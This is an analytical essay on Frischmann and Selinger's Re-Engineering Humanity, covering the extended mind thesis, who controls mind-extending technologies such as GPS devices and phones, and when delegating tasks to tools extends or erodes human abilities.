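# Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger on the extended mind and the outsourcing of thought

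## The extended mind thesis and what Frischmann and Selinger accept of it

*Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018) is a book by the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, of Villanova University, and the philosopher Evan Selinger, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, about how digital technology shapes the people who use it. Frischmann and Selinger worry that as companies put networked sensors and software into homes, workplaces and clothing, people will become easier to predict and eventually easier to program. In chapter 6 they apply this worry to the extended mind thesis, the claim that some tools, used in the right way, are literally parts of a person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Frischmann and Selinger grant it, then ask who controls the parts of a mind that lie outside the head and how relying on them affects a person's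 own abilities.

Frischmann and Selinger call the wider phenomenon techno-social engineering, which they define on page 4 as the processes in which technologies and social forces together affect how people think, perceive and act. An everyday case is the "I agree" button on a website. Hardly anyone reads the terms of service behind it, and Frischmann and Selinger hold that companies design these contracts so that reading them is pointless. The user sees the button and clicks. The button is the technological part, and contract law, which treats the click as acceptance, is the social part. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that people who click this way often enough will carry the habit into other settings, although on page 80 they still call this conditioning "postulated".

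### The argument of 1998

Clark and Chalmers argued in two stages, first about cognitive processes and then about beliefs. The first stage starts from the computer game Tetris, in which a player rotates falling shapes to fit the gaps below. One player judges the fit by rotating the shape mentally. Another presses a button that rotates it on the screen. A third, in the future, has a neural implant that can rotate the shape as fast as the computer does. The first player is plainly thinking, and the third seems to be thinking too. But the implant does the same computational work as the button. The only reason to count using the implant as thinking, but not using the button, would be that the implant is inside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

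The button case is a real example that Clark and Chalmers took from the psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. In 1994, Kirsh and Maglio calculated that mentally rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with the button takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move a shape they already know will fit.

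Clark and Chalmers drew a general rule from such cases. If a part of the world does something during a task that we would count without hesitation as part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. The name "parity principle" came later, in *Memento's Revenge*, where Clark replied to critics and slightly reworded the rule. Frischmann and Selinger quote this rewording on page 90. It adds the words "for that time", so that a tool belongs to the process only while the task lasts. The principle is a test for prejudice in which we classify a process as we would if we did not know where it took place. It does not require the tool to work the way neurons work.

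However, a person always has their brain with them, but has the Tetris button only while at the game. Clark and Chalmers thought this objection had some merit. They replied that a tool has to be reliably available when the person needs it, and their second example includes such a tool.

Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. Inga has an ordinary memory. Both hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto reads the same address in his notebook and walks there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, since most of what people believe is not in their thoughts at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also had the belief before he opened his notebook,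 because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for her. Together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains where he goes. If the entry had read 51st Street and his brain had been exactly the same, he would have walked to 51st Street. On this view, the notebook entry is part of what makes up Otto's belief.

The most common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that one could also describe Inga as believing only that her memory holds the address, but nobody does so because the extra step explains nothing. This answer works well for explaining Otto's walk but less well for explaining why he reached for the notebook, as Chalmers himself pointed out in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). The natural explanation is that Otto did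 not know where the museum was. Chalmers concluded that whether a belief counts as extended may depend on what one is trying to explain, but said he was, if anything, more confident of the thesis than he had been ten years before.

### The four conditions

Not everything a person consults becomes part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case that make it natural to speak of belief. Frischmann and Selinger list four conditions on page 90 and attribute the list to Clark and Chalmers, but its wording comes almost word for word from page 79 of Clark's 2008 book, not from their 1998 paper.

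| Condition | Clark and Chalmers, 1998 | Clark, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant | The resource is reliably available and the person typically uses it |
| Access | The information is directly available without difficulty | The information is easy to get at as and when the person needs it |
| Trust | Otto automatically endorses what he finds | The person more or less automatically endorses it, does not usually examine it critically, and trusts it about as much as a clear memory |
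| Past endorsement | Otto consciously endorsed the information at some time, and it is in the notebook for that reason | The same |

Most of the changes are slight, but the one to the trust condition is not. "The Extended Mind" (1998) says only that Otto endorses what he reads. Clark later added the remark about critical scrutiny, which gives Frischmann and Selinger grounds to object, since someone who never questions a source is not obviously in charge of it.

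Clark and Chalmers doubted the fourth condition from the start. They called its status "arguable" because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever having consciously endorsed them. They had no such doubt about the other three conditions, and Clark listed only those three in *Memento's Revenge*. In 2008 he put the fourth back, with the doubt attached, and explained that without it people would count as believing an enormous number of things they have never considered. Frischmann and Selinger list it on page 90 as one criterion among the rest.

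This matters for their favourite example, the GPS device. On page 91 they say that many drivers who use one meet the first three conditions but arguably not the fourth, past endorsement. Otto wrote his own entries, whereas a driver has never seen most of the map. If past endorsement is necessary, then the map is not among the driver's beliefs. Clark himself refused to count mobile access to Google because it fails the conditions of trust and past endorsement. Networked devices are an awkward fit for another reason, which Smart (2017) points out in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*. Otto's notebook contains its information, but a phone often has to fetch it, so a person can have the phone in hand and still be cut off from what they need.

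The GPS example still holds despite this. The four conditions in the 1998 paper concern stored beliefs, but a GPS device also works out routes. The parity principle applies directly to route planning because it is a process that anyone would call thinking if a driver did it in her head. Frischmann and Selinger reason this way on pages 93 and 94, where they concede that a person using GPS has extended her mind.

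### Extended cognition and the extended mind

Frischmann and Selinger distinguish the extended mind thesis from a weaker claim, which they call extended cognition. They illustrate the weaker claim with an example from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere (pp. 85–86). Few people can multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, but nearly anyone who went to school can do it with pen and paper, because the written layout breaks the problem into single-digit multiplications and short additions. On the common-sense view, the person did the multiplying and the marks on the paper were only inputs. On the extended cognition view, a system consisting of the person, the pen and paper, and the rules of calculation that earlier generations worked out did the multiplying. This leaves open whether the paper is part of anyone's mind. Defenders of the extended mind go further and hold that the pen and paper are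 part of the calculating person's mind (p. 90).

Clark and Chalmers used the terms differently. In their paper, "extended cognition" covers processes such as rotating a Tetris shape, and they introduce the extended mind when they turn from processes to beliefs. But they already regarded the extended process as the person's own thinking. They wrote that when a Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on the rack to find a word, the shuffling is part of thought, not of action. By the book's definitions, that is already a claim about the extended mind.

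In 2008 Clark qualified the thesis with the hypothesis of organism-centred cognition. It holds that human thinking sometimes extends literally into the surroundings, but that the organism, and within it the brain, remains the core and "currently the most active element". Otto's brain brings the notebook into use, and the notebook does nothing comparable. Frischmann and Selinger quote the hypothesis on page 91 as a recent statement of the core of the thesis, but Clark offered it more as a safeguard for readers who might hear that thought can extend beyond the body and forget how much of it still depends on the brain. The word "currently" allows for the brain's role to change, and a device that plans a route and revises it during the drive is much more active than a notebook.

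The main objection to the thesis is that being causally coupled to a mind does not make a tool part of it. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, point out that the nerve cells leading to a muscle are coupled to the muscle without being part of it, and see no reason why a notebook should become part of its owner's memory because the owner always carries and trusts it. Clark replies that he never argued from coupling alone, and that whether a tool is part of the mind depends on the role its stored information comes to play in guiding what the person does.

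### What the authors grant, and what they ask

Frischmann and Selinger accept the thesis, for their purposes, as "a metaphysically valid account of the human mind" (p. 92), and later repeat that they have accepted it for the sake of analysis and argument (p. 98). They do not defend it against Adams and Aizawa or anyone else. They reject the further assumption, which they find in Clark and Chalmers, that mind-extending tools are neutral and leave their users' autonomy intact.

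This concession does little to weaken their argument. A company that controls a navigation app can influence a driver whether the app is part of the driver's mind or only a source of information for it. But if the thesis is true, the influence is more serious. Near the end of their paper, Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. Someone who secretly rewrote Otto's notebook would then be interfering with Otto as well as with his property.

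That remark also shows that the two philosophers were aware of the ethical side. They asked whether Otto would believe what someone else had put into his notebook, but left the question open. Frischmann and Selinger concede that Clark has dealt with such matters "somewhat lightly". They complain that the literature on the extended mind has focused on other disputes and neglected the most important questions, which they set out on page 82.

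Frischmann and Selinger use the term "mind-extending technology" for a tool that takes over part of a person's thinking, such as a notebook, a GPS device or a smartphone. They first ask who is doing the thinking when a person uses one. This is easy to answer for Otto, because he wrote the notebook entries himself. They then ask what kinds of thinking the person and the technology each do, and how visible the technology's share is to the person. Otto can see the notebook's share, because he can read every page. Finally, they ask how technologically extended thinking affects the development of human capabilities. Otto's memory was already failing, so his case cannot show what a notebook does to a memory that still works.

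## Who controls the thinking when the tool belongs to someone else

Otto wrote every entry in his notebook, and nobody can change one without getting hold of it. A driver who follows a GPS device depends on a map, a routing program and a screen layout that other people made and can revise. Frischmann and Selinger build their argument about control on this difference (pp. 89–98). They do not number its steps, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

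1. A GPS device or a smartphone can be part of its user's mind.
2. Other people design such a device, own much of what runs on it, and can alter it for their own ends.
3. A tool can meet the conditions for being part of a mind without leaving its user autonomous.

Therefore, extending one's mind can put part of one's thinking under other people's control.

Autonomy here means a person's capacity to direct their own life by their own beliefs, preferences and choices. Frischmann and Selinger conclude that it is at risk mainly from networked technologies that others own and control (p. 92). Their conclusion doesn't cover paper notebooks or pocket calculators.

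Frischmann and Selinger use an extreme example on page 91 to separate mind extension from autonomy. In it, a woman has been brainwashed so thoroughly that nobody could tell her from a machine. She always has her source of instructions at hand, consults it routinely and believes it as readily as her own memory. She meets the conditions of constancy and trust, but nobody would call her autonomous. The example works, though it weakens the extended mind thesis less than it may seem to. Clark and Chalmers were asking when information counts as one of a person's beliefs. A belief that a cult has drilled into someone is still her belief, so there was little reason to expect a test for belief to also be a test for autonomy.

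### The driver and the route

Frischmann and Selinger count a GPS device's route planning as thinking, even though the device arguably fails the condition of past endorsement. The device tracks the car, calculates the steps of each possible route and usually sets the order in which the routes appear on screen. They then ask whose thinking this is.

A defender of the thesis could answer that the thinking is the driver's, since the device only recommends and she decides where to turn. Frischmann and Selinger find it odd to say that she alone is in charge of functions that engineers built into the device. The designers also take part in the thinking, and so do other drivers when the system uses their traffic reports. Frischmann and Selinger call this "techno-social thinking" (p. 94), in which a person extends their mind by drawing on cognitive resources that other people have put into a technology.

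However, someone can contribute to a person's thinking without controlling it. Whoever worked out the rules of long multiplication contributed to every calculation done with them since, but doesn't control the answers. By contrast, an engineer who changes how a routing program weighs tolls against travel time can change the routes of everyone who uses it tomorrow. Frischmann and Selinger seem aware of this difference, because on page 86 they advise analysts to look for the "control points" in a system of people and tools.

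Frischmann and Selinger tell two stories from their own driving (pp. 94–95). On a long trip, one of them used a GPS device that showed his speed and the time left to his destination, and he drove faster when he saw how much sooner he could arrive. They call this a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people's choices without removing any, and allow that the designers may not have intended it. The other used an app that updates its routes with data from its users. Very early in the morning, when there was no traffic, the app sometimes sent him along new stretches of road although he could see a shorter way. After talking to several taxi drivers, he concluded that the app was probably using his car to gather data.

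These are anecdotes. Nobody compared the first driver with people whose screens showed no arrival time, and nobody from the company confirmed the second driver's suspicion. A bad estimate of speeds on the shorter road would also explain the detours. If the second driver's suspicion is right, only his case shows someone else controlling part of a driver's thinking for their own ends, because the company used his time without telling him. The man who sped up could see the numbers and knew what he was doing, and possibly nobody had planned for him to speed up.

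### Phones, feeds and recommendations

In his foreword to Clark's 2008 book, Chalmers wrote that the iPhone he had bought a month earlier was already part of his mind. Frischmann and Selinger object that the iPhone, unlike Otto's notebook, was deliberately designed to give other parties access and control (p. 93). They recall that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan asked in the 1960s who owns people's "extended eyes".

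In their example, Chalmers asked his Facebook friends what to present to a TEDx audience. He described this as thinking with the help of others. Frischmann and Selinger point out that Facebook's algorithms, which outsiders cannot inspect, determine who sees a post near the top of the News Feed, who has to scroll down for it and who never sees it. Chalmers was therefore consulting friends whom Facebook had selected. They add that people who ask for advice in front of friends, colleagues and family will feel pressure to take it. That may be so, but people would feel the same pressure at a dinner party, and it has little to do with who owns the platform.

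Frischmann and Selinger rely on the writer Douglas Rushkoff for their example of Amazon. He argues that the company uses its recommendation engines to try to drive what people select. He also cites Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where in his view computers made the choices and people clicked as instructed. The passage is more a provocation than evidence, because it leaves out how often customers buy what Amazon recommends. Workers who carry out instructions for pay are also a poor example of people extending their own minds.

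Recommender systems are a more serious threat to autonomy than GPS. A driver tells the device where she wants to go and can judge a route by whether it gets her there, but a shopper who is only browsing has no such goal, and the things she is shown may help form the very preference by which she judges them. Recommender systems are also a weaker case of mind extension, since few people accept a suggested purchase as automatically as they accept a remembered address. Experiments are needed to find out how much feeds change people's choices.

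### Clark's answer

Clark had considered such worries in the last chapter of *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). He began with intrusion, imagining a world where people's cars report to their insurers and their toilets report to their doctors. He discussed possible responses, including accepting the loss of privacy as a fair trade, building tools that let people protect themselves, and changing social norms so that people are harmed less when others learn something sensitive about them. Frischmann and Selinger reply that Clark treats privacy mainly as a matter of what others find out (p. 97). They are more concerned with what others can do to a person with the same technology, such as deciding what she sees next.

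Clark answered the fear of losing control by arguing that people have always divided work between their bodies and the things they build. He saw clothes, cooking and writing as earlier examples of this, and found "no real loss of control on our part". He thought the conscious mind had only ever had gentle, indirect control over the structures around it. He admitted that clever infrastructure sometimes seems to threaten autonomy, but predicted that people would keep the kind of control they had always had. Frischmann and Selinger allow that he may be right and that the prediction is hard to evaluate, but they call it "wishful thinking at best", given how far techno-social engineering has already spread.

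Neither Clark nor his critics offer a way to measure control, so the exchange ends with the two sides expecting different things. But Clark's modest view of the conscious mind supports his critics more than it supports him. If people steer themselves largely through their surroundings, whoever arranges those surroundings has a good deal of power over them. The seller of a digital tool can often change it remotely after the sale, unlike the seller of a coat.

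Selinger and Clark had disagreed before. In *A moratorium on cyborgs* (2008), Selinger and Engström complained that computational metaphors for the mind were turning into prescriptions for how people should change themselves. Clark replied in *The frozen cyborg* (2008) that they were attacking an outdated picture of the machine, and that a modern idea of the cyborg could serve the critical discussion they wanted.

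Clark's appeal to history raises the fair objection that schools and advertisers also shape minds, even though no device becomes part of the mind. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Cyborgs r us*, holds that merging with technology brings familiar dangers. A child does not choose the curriculum, and the state that writes it has its own purposes. Schooling probably shapes people more deeply than any navigation app, because it lasts for years and supplies many of the concepts they later use to judge other things.

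A company can revise a person's map overnight, whereas a teacher cannot change the geography a former pupil remembers. Parents and critics can read a textbook, since the whole class has the same one, but nobody outside Facebook can read the rules it uses to order a feed. Advertisers have always studied their audiences, but they did not previously do so through devices people carry with them. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the biologist Rob Brooks argue in *The six-legged smart phone* that companies now know so much more than users that individual choice cannot reliably correct the imbalance, leaving people "individually outgunned". The power to adjust what a particular person sees, continually and out of sight, therefore seems greater than before, though it does not follow that networked tools have more influence overall than school does.

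### What Clark and Chalmers assumed

Frischmann and Selinger accuse extended mind theorists of treating tools as neutral, based partly on their reading of Clark and Chalmers. On page 91 they write that the two philosophers "appear to claim" that the person keeps full autonomy and alone works out how to use the tool and when the problem is solved.

The 1998 paper makes no such claim, and it never discusses autonomy. Clark and Chalmers wrote that the parts of a system made up of a person and a tool "jointly govern behaviour" (p. 8), which implies that the person does not have sole control. They allowed that one person's beliefs might lie partly in another person, such as a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals (p. 17). They also noted that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, but argued that this possibility does not stop her memories from being beliefs, and that the same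 applies to Otto's notebook (p. 15).

Frischmann and Selinger derive the claim from the conditions themselves, which they take to imply conscious choice and control. This is a strained reading of the trust condition, because endorsing something automatically means endorsing it without stopping to choose. That is why their brainwashed person can qualify.

Clark's remark about "no real loss of control" is better evidence for the charge, and so is Chalmers's cheerfulness about his iPhone. But a charge of omission would be easier to prove, and Will Stronge, who runs the Autonomy Institute, makes one in *The ethics of extension* (2026). He says that Clark and Chalmers do not take into account the companies that determine what a phone is and does. In *Reality+*, Chalmers compared relying on Google to relying on books, cars and furnaces. Stronge objects that Google is a private company that keeps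 earning money from each use. The argument about control needs only the charge of omission, because none of its premises depends on what Clark and Chalmers believed about autonomy.

### Misplaced trust

The premise that a GPS phone can be part of its user's mind is more open to attack. In *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Record and Miller argue that responsible drivers do not trust the phone automatically, as the extended mind thesis requires. They draw on Barry Brown and Eric Laurier's study of common problems with GPS navigation. Drivers enter the wrong destination, the map has a road name wrong, or an instruction comes too late for a safe turn at highway speed. Skilled drivers cope by reviewing the route before they leave, comparing instructions with road signs and ignoring the voice when they turn off for fuel. Only the most credulous drivers trust the device automatically, and some of them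 have followed it onto railway tracks or into the sea. Record and Miller think a theory would be strange if it counted the phone as part of these drivers' minds but not as part of careful drivers' minds. They conclude that the trust condition should be dropped and that the thesis needs rethinking.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny had objected that rivals can sabotage an external store of information much more easily than a memory. In reply, Clark conceded that if Otto grew suspicious of his notebook and began to check it, the notebook would at that point stop counting as an unproblematic part of his mind. Clark thought such cases were rare, but Record and Miller reply that with GPS they happen all the time. Because of his concession, Clark cannot answer them by saying that people double-check their memories too, and that a doubtful memory is still a memory.

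If they are right, the problem when a driver follows a bad route is misplaced trust, and a good part of the remedy is to check more. On Clark's own terms, the author who suspected the detours may not have been extending his mind while he doubted the app. Frischmann and Selinger could appeal instead to the parity principle, which includes no condition about trust.

Checking also has limits. A driver can use road signs to confirm that she is on the road the device named, but not to find out whether it left out a better one. The suspicious author noticed the detours because the streets were empty and a shorter way was apparent, and a stranger to the city would probably have noticed nothing. Record and Miller themselves observe that personalised maps show different businesses to different people, and that users cannot see how the selection works. Careful habits protect people from errors they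 can see on the road, but much less from someone else narrowing their options without their noticing. Relying on the device is enough to expose the driver to this kind of control, whether or not the device is part of her mind.

Generative AI complicates the matter further, because it produces material of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a smart racket that corrects a player's movements as she plays. It may feel to her like a perfect extension of her arm, but it anticipates what she is about to do and intervenes in ways she does not fully notice. They argue that trust and ease of use are not enough to settle whose activity this is, because those tests assume that the person is the only source of purposeful action. In another of their examples, a speaker is looking for a word to describe the philosopher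 Gilles Deleuze's prose when a colleague suggests "abstruse", and he adopts it as what he had wanted to say. Software can now suggest words mid-sentence in the same way.

On this account, when someone writes with such software, even a single word can raise the question of who is doing the thinking. This alone does not show that the company that owns the software is in control. A model may propose a word because it is likely in the context, and that word need not serve the company's purposes. Evidence of control would have to show that the company had trained or instructed the model to favour certain words or opinions, and that users took them up.

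### Protecting the device, and owning it

Other philosophers and lawyers have used the thesis to argue for stronger protection of the things people think with. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, ask what the thesis would mean for the right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference with their minds without their consent. They do not argue that the thesis is true, but say that if it is, someone who rips out the page with the museum's address just after Otto has said he wants to go there could infringe this right as much as someone who chemically altered Inga's memory.

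However, a rule against every change without consent would go too far. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe an app that supplies facts about women's basketball. Its maker corrects a fault that produces wrong answers. If the extended mind thesis is right, the maker has altered its users' beliefs, but the users wanted accurate facts and would have more reason to complain if the fault had stayed. This suggests that a change should be judged by whose purposes it serves, which is also the best way to understand Frischmann and Selinger's argument.

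Clowes and his co-authors also raise a practical difficulty. A cloud storage company that wants to leave its customers' minds alone must first find out which files count as part of someone's mind, and it can do that only by watching how people use them. A law that gave special protection to extended minds might therefore encourage the surveillance it was meant to prevent. Protecting everyone's files equally would avoid this, and no one would have to settle where the mind ends.

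Stronge would change who owns the tools. He asks what it means to pay a monthly rent for part of one's mind, and argues that technologies for core functions such as memory should not be privately owned. He looks to publicly funded development and cooperatives, with municipal water and electricity as precedents. This would remove the profit motive, but someone would still have to decide which route to show first, and a public agency can have purposes that its users do not share. Frischmann and Selinger's premise is about control by other people, whether or not they work for a company.

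Stronge also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Seth Lazar for AI assistants that run on a person's own device and answer only to that person. An assistant that no company could alter remotely would give its user much of the control that Otto has over his notebook. But Otto also knows where his entries came from, whereas the assistant's user would still depend on what its developers had trained it to do.

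## When delegation extends a person's abilities and when it erodes them

Even an AI assistant that answered only to its user would do some of her thinking for her, and she might get worse at doing it herself. Frischmann and Selinger's argument about abilities is about losses of this kind. It begins with outsourcing, which they define on page 29 as delegating physical, cognitive, emotional or ethical labour to a third party, often through a device or an app. They accept that people have good reasons to outsource, such as saving time, but attribute six effects to it (pp. 29–30):

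- Passivity: a person who accepts help makes less effort, and at some point becomes more of a spectator than a participant.
- Less agency: she takes part in less of the process, so her behaviour is less intentional and she loses some control.
- Less responsibility: she deserves less blame if things go badly and less credit if they go well.
- Ignorance: she does not fully know how the work gets done on her behalf.
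- Detachment: the experience becomes less intimate and, at the extreme, alienating.
- Dependence: once outsourcing is a habit, she may forget how to do the task or lose the motivation to get better at it.

Dependence takes time to develop, while the other effects can appear the first time someone hands over a task. The effect on responsibility is the least reliable, since a driver who follows her GPS the wrong way down a one-way street is still to blame. Someone who hires a plumber is passive, ignorant and dependent when it comes to her pipes, but few people would say the plumber has harmed her. The list helps identify what a person gives up, but not when giving it up is a mistake.

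The book's example of a "smart sock" illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether delegation extends or erodes a person's abilities. The sock monitors a baby's heart rate, oxygen level and skin temperature and sends alerts to the parents' phone (p. 36). Parents who rely on it may look in on the baby less often. But it also monitors the baby when nobody did before, such as at three in the morning, when the parents would probably be asleep. Frischmann and Selinger say that only time will tell whether such devices make parents less attentive.

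### The cane and the electrodes

Their main example of physical outsourcing is an experiment by Max Pfeiffer, a computer scientist at the University of Hannover. In *Cruise Control for Pedestrians*, Pfeiffer, Dünte and colleagues describe sticking electrodes to people's thighs to stimulate the sartorius, a long muscle that helps turn the leg outwards. When they stimulated the right leg as it swung forward, the foot came down at an angle and the walker veered right. In the laboratory, blindfolded volunteers turned an average of about 16 degrees per metre. The effect varied widely, and for three of the fourteen people in the final analysis it was too weak to steer them.

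Four men then walked two unfamiliar routes through a park, one of 991 metres and one of 552. An experimenter walked behind them and pressed a button to signal each turn. Two of the men said that after a few minutes they no longer thought about the signal, and one tried reading as he walked.

Frischmann and Selinger write that this kind of navigation "turns voluntary into involuntary behavior" (p. 32). That overstates what happened, because the men could stop at any time or turn the leg against the current. None of them minded being steered, and one compared the system to cruise control in a car. Frischmann and Selinger worry more about habitual use, which they think invites people to dissociate from their bodies and treat them as commodities. Four volunteers on walks of about 12 and 7 minutes can't show whether that would happen.

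Frischmann and Selinger contrast the electrodes with a blind person's cane, an example they take from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (p. 32). Someone who has mastered a cane no longer focuses on the cane itself but feels the pavement through it, as if it were a sense organ. An experienced driver relates to her car in a similar way, while a beginner has to think about where to put her hands.

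Suppose a woman wearing the electrodes has decided to walk to the station. Frischmann and Selinger allow that her autonomy would apparently be respected, provided the system took her straight there (p. 33). They object that someone who outsources walking to free her attention treats her body as an impediment. But this is an objection to an attitude that not every user would have. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the system could help disoriented elderly people find their way home, and such a person would regain an ability she had lost.

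Pfeiffer and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between information and actuation. When a navigation system gives information, the user must perceive, interpret and act on it. Actuation skips these steps and moves the muscle directly. The blind woman uses information from her cane to decide where to put her foot, whereas the electrodes produce the turn themselves. However, a GPS device also gives only information, and "turn right now" leaves the driver very little to interpret. Whether delegation extends or erodes an ability therefore depends on how much of the activity the person still carries out, whatever form the signal takes.

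### A test for extension and erosion

Frischmann and Selinger give no formal test for telling extension from erosion, so the one below is reconstructed from these cases and from page 208, where they imagine a person who delegates navigation, sensing and movement to a machine. If she is "otherwise mentally engaged", they write, one might infer that she has extended her mind, and perhaps the technology is "additive rather than subtractive".

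1. Does the user still perceive, judge and adjust while the tool is working?
2. If the tool has taken over some of this, does she use the attention it frees for other thinking or activity that she values?
3. After long use, can she do as much without the tool as she could have done if she had never had it?

A tool extends a person's abilities if the answers are yes, and erodes them if the answers are no. Most tools get mixed answers.

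| Tool | What the user still does | What she gains | What she can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cane | Explores the ground and chooses each step | A sense of the ground ahead | As much as before |
| Electrodes | Walks and watches for obstacles | Attention for talking, reading or looking around | Unknown, because the volunteers used them only briefly |
| GPS device | Drives, and follows or ignores the instructions | Easy travel to unfamiliar places | Possibly less than if she had planned her own routes |
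| Otto's notebook | Writes the entries and decides what to do | Facts he would otherwise forget | No less because of the notebook, since his illness is what weakens his memory |

The question about freed attention reveals a tension between two passages in the book. On page 33, Frischmann and Selinger describe someone who outsources walking to think about other things as treating her body as an obstacle. On page 208, they count her thinking about other things as a reason to say that the machine has added to her mind. They don't reconcile the two passages. They could say that mental activity is a gain that the losses may outweigh, but then the test can only list gains and losses, and someone has to weigh them.

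People also can't freely choose how to use the attention they save. Pfeiffer hoped to free walkers from staring at phone maps, but according to the book, he told *Wired* that most of his volunteers wanted to check their email as they walked (p. 31). Frischmann and Selinger expect employers to notice that people have more time for work and to ask more of them, which would make it harder for anyone to take a walk offline (p. 32).

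Clark would probably object to judging a tool by what its user can do without it. He holds that equipment can become part of a person, and on that view, asking how well a blind woman gets around without her cane is a bit like asking how well she walks without one of her legs. It is still worth asking what people can do without a tool if the tool can fail, or if it replaces something they could have learned to do themselves.

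### Krakauer's two kinds of tool

David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, judges the tools people think with solely by what their users can do without them. In Nautilus, he divides these tools into complementary and competitive ones. An abacus is complementary because expert users can learn to move the beads in their heads without it. Krakauer says the same of maps, which cartographers memorise. A calculator or GPS device is competitive because it makes people more capable while they have it, but when they lose it they are "no better than when we started".

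By this definition, a competitive tool need not erode a person's abilities. Someone who is no better at arithmetic after ten years with a calculator has failed to gain a skill, but she hasn't lost one. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher adds to the definition that she may be worse than before. He also finds the division too simple. An abacus, like training wheels on a bicycle, can be put away once the user has learned the skill. A pen and notepad, like the cane, are aids that a person goes on using. Danaher thinks much better with his pen and notepad than without them, yet they don't do his thinking for him.

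Danaher also objects that a tool changes which tasks people have to perform. A person who previously only had to remember what to do now has to write a to-do list, keep it and look at it. Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and Danaher replies that writing freed people to do more with what they knew. The novelist R. Scott Bakker, whom Danaher quotes, concludes that we can't use Krakauer's division to judge which tools are good, since nobody knows how AI will change the tasks people face.

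This is a strong reply to a general fear of competitive tools, but Danaher thinks it works less well against Selinger's narrower claim that some activities have value because a person is consciously present in them. If an app sends a man's partner a message saying how much he loves her, he hasn't thought of her. That detachment is a loss even if he can still write such messages himself. The argument doesn't easily apply to navigation, which most people do to get somewhere.

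### Experience lost now and abilities never developed

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Kelly think that navigation has value of its own. Frischmann and Selinger quote a passage (p. 98) in which Dreyfus and Kelly admit that they have a poor sense of direction and see the appeal of GPS. But they say that a driver who uses it needs no sense of where she is, where she is going or how to get there, and that she stops noticing landmarks, street signs, the wind and the height of the sun. They find this "deeply dehumanizing" and compare the driver to a character in a Beckett play without the jokes.

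Frischmann and Selinger distinguish static from dynamic costs in this complaint (pp. 98–99). Static costs are the experiences a person misses while using the device, and dynamic costs are the missed chances to practise and develop her abilities. A woman who uses GPS for one drive to her sister's house misses a little of the scenery and almost no practice. If she uses it for every drive for ten years, she may never learn how the parts of her city fit together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, citing a study of London taxi drivers, calls effects of this kind "anti-developmental".

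The static cost depends heavily on the driver. Before GPS, she was more likely to follow signs to the motorway or read directions off a piece of paper than to navigate like the Phoenician sailors Dreyfus and Kelly compare her with. The columnist David Brooks described handing over this work as "nirvana" (p. 81). She can judge for herself whether she misses it.

Dynamic costs are harder for her to judge, because they depend on what she would have learned otherwise. An adult who stops planning routes may notice that she has become worse at it, but a child who has always had GPS has no earlier ability to compare with. This difficulty is the best reason to take dynamic costs seriously even when users are content, though it doesn't show how large those costs are.

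### Weighing gains against losses

The philosopher Richard Heersmink accepts that such losses are real. In a passage that Frischmann and Selinger quote (p. 100), he says that navigation systems make people's internal maps less detailed, that constant use of calculators may leave people worse at arithmetic, and that people put less effort into memorising what they can easily look up. But many people now have their devices with them nearly all the time. Heersmink suggests that one possible approach is to weigh the advantages against the disadvantages and accept the changes in people's abilities if the advantages are greater.

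Frischmann and Selinger reply first with the example of the US Navy, which stopped teaching its sailors to navigate by the stars and resumed about a decade later (p. 100). It had come to worry that in a major war an enemy might shoot down the GPS satellites or, more probably, jam or hack their signal. The example shows that an enthusiastic institution can overlook a serious drawback, but it is hardly an argument against weighing drawbacks. The Navy corrected its mistake by taking into account the risk that GPS would fail, and Heersmink could welcome that. A navy also needs only some of its sailors to be able to navigate by the stars, so the case doesn't show that everyone should keep up a skill they rarely need.

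Their other reply is a thought experiment that removes the risk of failure (p. 101). They imagine that every baby receives a GPS chip at birth. The operation is painless and does no damage. The chip works everywhere, never makes a mistake, and can't be hacked. It gives directions only when the person's brain asks for them, so it doesn't distract her. Everyone's sense of direction improves. Frischmann and Selinger still think there is a problem, because people who are comfortable leaving all navigation to a chip will find it harder to resist automating their work, their bodies and their minds. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is "ultimately the wrong framework".

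The conclusion is too strong. If accepting the chip makes people more likely to accept something worse, that risk counts against the chip, and a careful analysis would include it and estimate how likely it is. Frischmann and Selinger say that they want to show the limits of "micro-level considerations", and the example does show the limits of an analysis that looks only at one device and one user. Parents who considered only their own child might all reasonably choose the chip and together produce a society that none of them wanted.

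Frischmann and Selinger give better grounds for doubting cost-benefit analysis in the next chapter, where they write that people hold many values that often can't be measured on one scale, and that we understand very little about what causes what (p. 103). The chip adds another difficulty because people who had it from birth would judge it by preferences it had helped to form. Their satisfaction would therefore prove little. Weighing costs and benefits still has some use, but the result may depend on whose preferences one counts.

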